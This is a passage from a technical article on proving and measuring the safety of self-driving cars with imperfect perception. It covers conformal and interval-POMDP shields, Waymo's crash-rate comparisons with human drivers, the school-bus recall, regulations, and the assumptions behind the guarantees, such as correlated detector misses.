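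In the other 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the computed set, so the theorem did not apply. Miao and colleagues had trained another neural network to produce the sets, using about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states from three hours of simulated driving. On test data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so a car that made ten decisions a second would act on a wrong set almost once a second. Most of the scenarios were safe anyway, which shows that an occasional wrong set is often harmless.

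At the van, the method would behave like the worst-case planner. The car creeps as long as "present" is among the states that could have produced an empty frame, because "present" is the riskiest of them.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also produces sets, but with a chosen probability of containing the truth. It needs a trained network and a separate collection of labelled examples, called the calibration data. A common version for a network that gives each label a probability works like this:

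1. For each calibration example, compute a score equal to one minus the probability that the network gave to the true label. A high score means that the network did badly.
2. Sort the scores. With 100 examples and a target of 95%, take the 96th smallest.
3. For a new image, keep every label with a score no higher than that value.

If the 96th smallest score is 0.98, the set contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 2%. For an empty frame, if the network gives a 3% probability that a pedestrian is present, the set contains both "present" and "absent", but at 0.5% it contains only "absent".

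The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 95%, however inaccurate the network is. An inaccurate network produces larger sets. The proof requires the calibration data and the new image to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

The 95% is an average over all images, so a method can achieve it and still miss every pedestrian. If only 5% of vans have a pedestrian behind them, a method that always outputs "absent" is right 95% of the time. A designer can avoid this by calibrating separately on images that contain a pedestrian, so that the 95% applies to those images as well.

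The same steps work for predictions of movement. Suppose prediction software forecasts where 100 recorded pedestrians will be one second later, and the 96th smallest of its errors is 0.9 metres. A circle with a radius of 0.9 metres around the next forecast then contains the pedestrian's true position with a probability of at least 95%, and a planner can keep the car out of the circle. In 2024, Shili Sheng and colleagues applied conformal prediction to POMDP planning among moving agents. The circles are usually much smaller than reachable sets, which must contain every position a person could physically reach, but a pedestrian the car has never seen has no forecast and therefore no circle. With ten pedestrians, the simplest way to contain all of them with a probability of 95% is to aim for 99.5% for each, which requires at least 199 calibration examples.

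*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) builds a shield on conformal sets. It starts from a shield designed for perfect perception, which lists the allowed actions in each true state. The new shield allows an action only if the original shield allows it in every state in the conformal set. If no action meets this condition, the system is *stuck*, and a person or a fallback has to take over.

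The test used a simulated robot standing in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimated the robot's position from camera images as one of 15 combinations of sideways offset and heading. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures but produced larger sets of possible positions, so the robot got stuck more often. At 95% confidence, the robot completed more runs than it did with a shield that used only the network's best guess, but at 99% or higher it completed fewer.

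Scarbro and colleagues wanted to prove that each allowed action is safe with the chosen probability, but they left this for future work because adding a shield breaks exchangeability. The shield changes which positions the aircraft visits and therefore which images it sees, so the images no longer resemble the calibration data. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating. Dean and colleagues had already pointed out that data collected with one controller differ from what the next controller will encounter.

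### Beliefs from a vision network's output

Prediction sets discard most of the information in a network's output. Pedestrian probabilities of 3% and 60% can both produce the set {present, absent}, although a planner with a belief would treat them very differently. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale et al., 2026) incorporates the probabilities directly into the belief.

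The obstacle is that Bayes' rule needs the probability of the observation given the state, and nobody can write down the probability of a particular camera image. Image classifiers provide the reverse, a probability $f(s \mid z)$ of each state $s$ given the image $z$. Schäfers and colleagues use Bayes' rule to convert one into the other. Under the assumption that all states are equally common before the image arrives, the probability of the image cancels out, leaving

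$$b'(s') = \frac{f(s' \mid z)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} f(s'' \mid z)\,\bar b(s'')},$$

where $\bar b$ is the belief after the forecast step. They prove that this equals the ordinary belief update if the classifier's probabilities are exact.

The assumption about equally common states matters at the van. A classifier trained on equal numbers of images with and without a pedestrian would, if it were as informative as the example detector, give "present" a probability of 29% after an empty frame. The formula then gives

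$$\frac{0.29 \times 0.05}{0.29 \times 0.05 + 0.71 \times 0.95} \approx 2.1\%,$$

the correct belief. A classifier trained on ordinary streets, where 5% of vans hide a pedestrian, would already include that 5% in its output and report 2.1%. Multiplying by the 5% belief again gives 0.1%, about a nineteenth of the correct value, even though the classifier is perfectly accurate for its training data. The designer has to balance the training images or divide the output by how common each state was among them.

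A network's confidence is also often a poor measure of its reliability. Schäfers and colleagues estimate the network's uncertainty about each image, then either ignore the image if the uncertainty is above a threshold or give it less weight. In one of their test problems, a car at a junction should cross only if the light is green and no ambulance is coming. The car receives photographs of real traffic lights and the output of an imperfect siren detector.

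With clean photographs, the planner averaged a reward of −3.6, compared with −3.3 for a planner that was told the colour of the light and −15.4 for one that ignored the camera. Corrupting the photographs worsened results faster at the junction than in the other test problems, because the network was often confident and wrong. Its uncertainty estimate could not flag the images it misread with confidence, so neither remedy removed them. No guarantee covers this case, because the theorem applies only to exact probabilities.

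### Interval POMDPs

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) keep the belief but do not assume that the observation model is exact. They assume that the car's motion is known exactly and that the perception software has a finite number of outputs. For each true state and output, they count how often the pair occurs in labelled data and compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability of that output in that state. Using these intervals as the observation probabilities makes the model an *interval POMDP*.

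All the intervals have to contain their true values at once. If each of $m$ intervals has a probability $\alpha$ of missing, the probability that at least one misses is at most $m\alpha$. A model with 16 states and 16 outputs has 256 intervals, so for 95% confidence in the whole model, the designer has to limit each interval's failure probability to about 0.02%, which makes the intervals wider. The confidence that the whole model is right is called $\lambda$.

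With intervals, Bayes' rule gives a set of new beliefs instead of one. At the van, one empty frame changes the belief from 5% to a range of 1.6% to 2.6%, and a second changes that range to 0.5% to 1.4%. In larger models, the exact set soon has too many corners to compute. Scarbro and Mangal replace it with an *envelope*, which stores only the lowest and highest possible probability of each state. For every new observation, the software finds each limit by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Its simplifications can make the envelope too large but never too small, so the envelope always contains the true belief if the intervals are right.

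The envelope also allows the detection rate to change from frame to frame within its interval. If the van's detector gives an empty frame and then a report, the envelope includes the possibility that the rate was 50% in the first frame and 70% in the second, which puts the highest belief at 48%. If the rate had to be the same in both frames, the highest belief would be 40%. Allowing the rate to vary protects the car when conditions change between frames, but makes it more cautious than necessary when they don't.

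The rule for admitting an action starts, as in the conformal shield, from a list $\Omega(s)$ of the actions allowed in each true state $s$. The new shield allows action $a$ if

$$\min_{b \in \hat B}\ \sum_{s:\, a \in \Omega(s)} b(s) \;\ge\; \beta,$$

where $\hat B$ is the envelope and $\beta$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. In words, even under the least favourable belief in the envelope, the probability that the action is on the list for the true state must be at least $\beta$. At the van, driving on is on the list only for "absent". With $\beta = 0.99$, the shield allows it after three empty frames, when the highest belief in "present" is 0.7%. A belief-support shield would never allow it.

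The theorem combines the threshold with a number $\gamma$, the lowest probability that an action on the list keeps the system in the safe region for one more step. If the system starts in the safe region and takes only allowed actions, then with a confidence of at least $\lambda$ in the data,

$$P(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H.$$

The proof multiplies the two probabilities, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, at each of the $H$ steps. The result, $(\beta\gamma)^H$, describes the chance of a safe run if the labelled data were representative enough for the intervals to be right, and $\lambda$ describes the chance that they were.

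Each interval applies to one true state, so it stays valid when a new controller visits different states, which is the advantage over conformal sets. The intervals can still become wrong if the detection rate within a state changes, for example in weather missing from the labelled data.

### The shields on a taxiway and a grid

Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on four benchmarks, none of which involves road driving. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must follow the centre line of a taxiway for 20 steps. The model has 16 states and 16 outputs, and its error rates come from tests of a real vision network. In Obstacle, an agent moves for 25 steps on a 49-cell grid and must avoid some of the cells, but it receives only three different observations. The other two benchmarks are a balancing problem and another 49-cell grid on which the agent must also refuel.

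A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposed each action. If the shield blocked it, the system took a random allowed action instead. If the shield allowed no actions, the run ended as stuck. The table gives each shield's results over 200 runs at the threshold where it had the fewest failures. In the remaining runs, the system reached the end safely.

| Shield | TaxiNet: failed | TaxiNet: stuck | Obstacle: failed | Obstacle: stuck |
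|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 5.5% | 80.5% |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8.5% | 86% |
| Single belief, treating measured rates as exact | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52.5% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1% | 99% |
| Belief support (Carr and colleagues) | 9% | 91% | 1% | 99% |

The belief-support shield failed on TaxiNet because its winning region was empty. The vision network confuses so many positions that every support the aircraft could reach contained states requiring conflicting actions, such as a left turn in one and a right turn in another. No action was certain to be safe, and almost every run ended immediately. The shield that used only the latest observation had nearly the same result because a single image leaves several positions plausible. The envelope and single-belief shields did better because they combined evidence over time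 and ignored very unlikely positions.

The advantage of the envelope over a single belief is less clear than it looks in the table. On TaxiNet, the envelope did best with a threshold of 0.90. At 0.95, the threshold used for the single belief, it failed in 34% of runs, about as often as the single belief (35.5%). A stricter threshold should not cause more failures, so either chance or the random replacement actions must have played a large part. On Obstacle, both shields used 0.95 and the envelope clearly failed less often, but mostly because more of its runs got stuck. Of the runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope and 34% with the single belief.

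The envelope's advantage on TaxiNet was larger when an optimiser chose the error rates within the intervals to cause as many failures as possible. The envelope then failed in 27% of runs and the single belief in 37.5%, but the envelope got stuck in 34.5% of runs and the single belief in 14%. If the designer instead picks the threshold that completes the most runs, the single belief does better under the ordinary error rates. It completes 63% of runs on TaxiNet against the envelope's 53%, and 42% on Obstacle against 31%.

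Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal one, using the perception data from the earlier taxiway simulation. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At 95% confidence, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The conformal shield treats each image separately, so it cannot use earlier images to narrow down the position.

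The envelope is also slow. On TaxiNet, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, while the single belief took about 9 microseconds. A car that makes ten decisions a second has only 100 milliseconds for each one. The envelope was too slow to use on the balancing problem, which has only 82 states, far fewer than the 50,000 in the earlier street scene with two other road users.

### How a guarantee per step decays

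A bound that multiplies a probability at every step falls quickly. On TaxiNet, $\gamma$ is 1, so a threshold of 0.95 over 20 steps guarantees only

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

In the tests, 66% of runs at that threshold avoided failure. On Obstacle, the guarantee was 28% and the measured figure was 94%. The bound is low because it assumes every step carries the largest risk the shield allows, whereas most steps carry much less. The measured figures also count stuck runs as successes, and many of those ended before they could fail.

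| Time at ten decisions a second | Steps | Guarantee at 0.95 per step | Failure per step allowed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 60% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.6% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | practically 0 | 3 in 10 million |

The last figure follows from $-\ln(0.99)/36{,}000 \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-7}$. Even a car that met it could have one failure in every 100 hours.

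It is hard to establish such a small probability from labelled data. Conformal prediction with a failure probability of 2.8 in 10 million needs about 3.6 million calibration examples, because with fewer, the prediction set must include every label. With the interval method, even if the van's detector found the pedestrian in all $n$ images, the interval would still include miss rates up to about $3.7/n$. For a single empty frame to bring the belief below 2.8 in 10 million, $n$ would have to be about 700,000, with no misses.

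The requirement is easier to meet if the designer assigns risk to each hazard instead of each tenth of a second. If a car passes 50 such vans in an hour and faces no other danger, a collision probability of 0.02% per van gives it a 99% chance of an hour without a collision. Since a hidden pedestrian steps out 20% of the time, the car may drive on once its belief that one is there falls below 0.1%. Even at the lowest detection rate in the interval, 50%, that takes six empty frames, or 0.6 seconds. But this again assumes independent errors, and a detector that misses a pedestrian because her coat matches the wall behind her will probably miss her in all six frames.

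## Judging safety by driving record instead of proof

Companies that already carry passengers without a driver rely mostly on evidence other than proofs. Their cars use neural networks for much of their perception, prediction and planning, and no existing method can prove that such large networks will keep a car safe on a real street. The companies instead test the software in simulation, put it on the road, count the crashes per mile and let outsiders review the safety argument. Measuring a crash rate requires no observation model, and the rate includes crashes caused by missed pedestrians, wrong predictions and late braking, even when engineers did not anticipate those failures.

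Before each release, Waymo tests the new version against acceptance criteria. It also maintains a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough to run without a driver. The stated goal is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is judged from evidence, not proved as a theorem. Crash data after the release show whether the judgement was sound.

Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These figures depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

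A learned planner can still run alongside a rule-based layer. Nvidia's driving software, which Mercedes-Benz uses, runs an end-to-end network (one that turns camera images into a driving plan) in parallel with a conventional system that acts as a guardrail. Waymo has described a separate onboard check of the paths its model generates. Mobileye uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the same purpose. Any guarantee then comes from the checking layer and covers only the objects that perception reports to it.

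### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety by death rate alone. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than theirs. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would have taken 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

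By June 2026, Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in the first 127 million miles, neither directly Waymo's responsibility. With two deaths on record, RAND's test would require about 580 million miles. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison would require around two billion.

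Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Zipper's article that Waymo's record of one death per 64 million miles is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. But the average counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's figure includes every fatal crash that involved one of its cars. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, allows a closer comparison. In Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, they would have had about 2.8 in 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. That difference is too small to show which is safer, and Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

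### The newest comparison with human drivers

Injuries are common enough to count. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes, with the human rate taken as exact.

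| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury, at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

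The pedestrian row matters most for the van example, and it covers collisions like the one in Santa Monica. It combines people who stepped out from behind something with those in plain view, so it cannot show how well the cars handle occlusion. The front-to-rear row has the smallest reduction, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

The first row is based on three crashes. Waymo uses the police report to determine whether a crash was serious, and marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three of the crashes with unknown severity were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

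Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*. They read every crash report that operators of driverless cars sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

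Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but on very few miles. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and, instead of raising the police figures, removed minor crashes from Waymo's count.

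A comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo uses the human rate from IIHS and the crash rate from Waymo's own broader count. Across all cities, Waymo then has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 55% instead of 82%. Waymo's rate is still lower, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the intervals in the table suggest.

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's research centre for transport technology, objects in Zipper's article that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Both comparisons partly address this by leaving out freeways. But in the IIHS study, 48% of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. The researchers could not correct for this difference because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit.

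Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect using crash reports from all operators. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Leaving out the empty cars raised the first figure to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that crashes fell in general, but it doesn't establish exactly how much injuries fell.

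There is also disagreement about how good a driver the car should have to beat. The average human driving record includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline, but warn that beating it does not make a car safe. After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo cited a simulated comparison with an attentive driver. It cannot make the same comparison with road data, because nobody knows how many miles attentive drivers drive.

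Recent human-driven models are a somewhat stricter benchmark than all human-driven cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for recent models. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* proposed comparing robotaxis with the professional drivers they would replace. Its researchers later retracted their safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*. That comparison is still worth making, but no reliable version exists yet.

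None of these rates applies to other companies. American operators must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains.

### New software, new cities and rare situations

A crash rate describes the software that drove the miles, and developers replace that software often. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo pools data from all its software versions, as researchers do for other safety technologies, because smaller samples give weaker statistical evidence.

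Waymo's fleet is now large enough to do part of what Koopman asks. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and 271.3 million six months later, an average of nearly four million miles a week. To show that a new version causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury. That would take about four weeks, with the public as test subjects. The same test for deaths would take about 70 weeks, and Waymo would have replaced the software long before then.

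Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions even if the software stays the same. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in places where Waymo later starts operating. For example, none of the five areas in Waymo's comparison gets much snow.

A fleet's average safety record may not reflect a rare hazard until one of its cars encounters it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another recall that year concerned cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. In both cases Waymo first restricted where or when the cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. A formal proof would also have missed these hazards unless its model included floods and construction zones.

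The driving record also reflects help from remote staff. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's centre for autonomy and robotics, points out in Zipper's article that the public does not know how much these staff help the cars. An independent auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance meets industry practice, but a crash rate still measures the cars and the staff together.

### The school-bus recall

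In Texas, as in other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from delaying buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

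The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 14 million miles before the update began. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so the injury and airbag rates could not have revealed the defect.

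Violations continued after the update. In one case, in Austin in January 2026, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), so comparing the car with the drivers around it would not have shown that it was unusually dangerous.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall fixed the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools in Austin had documented 19 school-bus violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's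 *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This may mean that later changes worked, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

A proof of collision avoidance would not have covered the rule against passing a stopped school bus either. A car that rolls past the bus with no child within reach satisfies the safety property but breaks the law. Even a worst-case planner that allowed for a child hidden in front of the bus would break the law, because it would creep past at a speed that let it stop for the child.

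An engineer could write the rule into the property by treating any movement past a bus with flashing lights as a bad state. A shield with this rule would probably have prevented the September violations, because those cars had recognised the bus and stopped for it. It would have failed in January if it had relied on the remote assistant's answer.

### What rules and standards ask for

Current rules call for evidence and argument from manufacturers, and none of the main ones requires a mathematical proof of how a planner behaves. The US federal government does not approve automated driving software before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that do not cover planning, while NHTSA collects crash reports and can demand recalls. Proposed federal legislation was stalled in July 2026, according to Axios.

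Countries that apply United Nations vehicle regulations do require approval. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, comes closest to a formula for behaviour. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision as long as the time to impact, when the other vehicle enters the lane, is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The regulation attaches conditions, such as how long the other vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible. Approval authorities check compliance through audits and tests, and the manufacturer does not have to prove that the planner meets the limit in every case.

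The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, which no manufacturer could demonstrate by driving before launch. Manufacturers therefore have to use analysis, simulation and limited road tests to show that their vehicles are safe enough. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a qualitative standard, requiring at least the safety of a careful and competent human driver.

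ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two industry standards that describe how to build a safety argument. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as when a camera misreads a scene or the planner has no rule for it. It requires developers to search for situations that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from the known ones, and show by testing that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low.

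UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as a principal author, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address. It does not prescribe a technology or a maximum crash rate. A developer may include a proof about the planner in the case, but must then also give evidence that the proof's assumptions hold on the road.

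## Do the assumptions behind the guarantees hold on the road?

A proof applies only to cars and roads that fit its assumptions, whereas a crash rate includes the effects of any assumptions that are wrong. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on controlling and verifying machines that combine software with physical parts. Safety was the most common guarantee in these papers. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 54% concerned the mathematical model and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. They suggest that many papers implicitly assume accurate sensing.

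| Method | Assumes about the sensors | Assumes about the road |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP planning and chance constraints | known error rates, usually independent between frames | correct probabilities for how people move |
| Reachable sets | every object in view is detected | people keep to speed limits, physical limits and listed rules |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | correct distances and speeds | limits on how hard each car brakes |
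| Belief-support shields | a complete list of possible outputs in each state | a complete list of states and movements |
| Conformal sets | new images resemble the calibration images | depends on the planner |
| Interval POMDPs | true error rates lie inside the measured intervals | exactly known motion, finitely many states |

### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

The calculations for the van example treated each frame as independent evidence. In an alternative model, detection depends only on where the pedestrian is standing. A head or a foot shows for 60% of hidden pedestrians, and the detector reports them in every frame. The van completely blocks the view of the other 40%, and the detector never reports them. A false alarm also repeats in every frame.

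The first empty frame still lowers the belief that a pedestrian is there from 5% to 2.1%, because it rules out a partly visible pedestrian. The second and third frames add no information, so the correct belief stays at 2.1%. A planner that assumes independent errors lowers it to 0.9% after the second frame and 0.4% after the third. It then calculates a collision risk of 0.07%, which is below the 0.1% limit, and drives on, although the true risk is 0.42%.

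Repeated false alarms cause the opposite error. Two reports in a row raise the belief to 98% if errors are independent, but leave it at 61% if whatever causes a false alarm in the first frame causes another in the second.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) tested a lidar detector on 25,200 recorded frames, about 1.4 hours of driving. Three misses could have caused a severe crash if the vehicle ahead had been standing still. They lasted 17 frames in total, an average of 1.1 seconds each at five frames a second. The detector found about 90% of objects overall. If its errors had been independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing an object six frames in a row would have been about one in a million.

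Three misses are a small sample, and a commercial car combines several sensors, so its misses may be rarer and shorter. But a gap of about a second is long enough to be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car that lost sight of the vehicle ahead on a highway. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected, much as Uber's software did in Tempe after each change of label.

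Some misses are shorter. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) examines misses that last a single frame between successful detections. The assumption of independent errors fits these better than it fits long misses. But *Following the Flow* (2026) reports that the detectors it used for comparison often missed small objects in bursts.

Developers usually test a detector on single frames, but the danger comes from a sequence of errors. A single-frame detection rate of 60% is not enough to work out how often the detector will miss the same pedestrian three times in a row. *The missing link* (2021), on how to argue that perception software is safe, therefore calls for an explicit formula that links single-frame test results to the danger from sequences of errors.

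Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, partly solve the problem by adding a yes-or-no feature, "detectable", to each object's state. In their example, a lidar detector loses a distant car for three frames and then finds it again. Before the gap, the tracker gives a 99.9% probability that the car exists. By the third missed frame, this probability falls to 11% if the tracker assumes independent errors and a 5% miss rate, but only to 87.5% if it assumes that one miss makes another likely.

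In tests on recorded traffic with three detectors, modelling persistent misses raised a standard tracking score by only 0.2 to 1.3 points out of 100. Modelling persistent false alarms raised it by 5 to 14 points, which is good evidence that false alarms repeat. The small gain for misses is weaker evidence about safety, because the score averages over all vehicles and long misses are rare.

Under a similar model, a second miss at the van might be 70% likely after a first, instead of 40%. The belief after three empty frames would then be 1.1%, and the car would need six frames instead of three to meet the 0.1% limit. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses the same kind of model in simulation, with average miss durations of up to ten seconds. If misses last that long, waiting is almost useless, and the car has to move to get a better view.

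A POMDP can handle repeated errors, and its proofs still hold, if the state includes detectability. The designer must then measure how long misses last as well as how often they occur.

### Objects that the model leaves out

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so no observation can reveal a state that the model leaves out. Suppose a child on an electric scooter is waiting behind a van, and the designer has listed only "pedestrian" and "nobody" as possible states. If the detector doesn't recognise the scooter, each frame without a detection raises the car's estimate of the probability that the space is empty.

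Worst-case planners have the same weakness. The limit of 2.75 metres per second at the van was calculated for a pedestrian moving at no more than 2 metres per second. A scooter at 6 metres per second would cover the 1.5 metres to the car's path in a quarter of a second, which would reduce the safe speed to 0.25 metres per second.

The denominator of Bayes' rule, $\eta$, can serve as a partial warning. If no state in the model makes an observation likely, $\eta$ is close to zero, so either something rare has happened or the model is incomplete. But perception software that must choose from a fixed list of labels may give an unfamiliar object a familiar label, and then $\eta$ looks normal. A catch-all label helps only if the planner is cautious around objects that have it. Uber's software had the label "other", but it assumed that such objects would stay still.

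Another option is to monitor the neural network directly. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews several methods. Out-of-distribution detectors flag inputs that differ from the training data. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large error suggests that the car has encountered something new.

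False alarms limit how much a car can rely on such monitors. Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains an unforeseen object, and a monitor flags 90% of those frames and 1% of ordinary ones. It would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every true one. At ten frames a second, a car that braked for every alarm would brake about once every ten seconds.

A monitor can also check the car's behaviour against a formal specification, but according to *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), writing one remains an open challenge when the system relies on learned perception. An engineer can easily formalise "keep at least five metres from the vehicle ahead", but not "notice anything the network has never seen".

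### When conditions change

Measured error rates help only if they still apply on the road. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. *Control-based shift* happens when the car drives differently from the vehicle that collected the data. It then encounters some states more often and others less often, but the probability of each sensor output in a given state stays the same. *Deployment shift* changes those probabilities, for example when fog makes pedestrians harder to detect.

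| Method | The car's driving changes | Fog changes the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | guarantee fails without recalibration | guarantee fails |
| POMDP with fixed error rates | still valid | fails |
| Interval POMDP | still valid | valid while the new rates stay inside the intervals |
| Belief supports | still valid | valid unless an output occurs that the model treats as impossible |

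Whether a change counts as control-based or deployment shift depends on the model's states. The van model has only two states, "present" and "absent". If a car collects its data 20 metres from the van and later creeps to within 3 metres, the detection rate for "present" changes, even though only the car's driving has changed. Adding distance to the state would solve this, but the designer would need enough labelled images for every distance.

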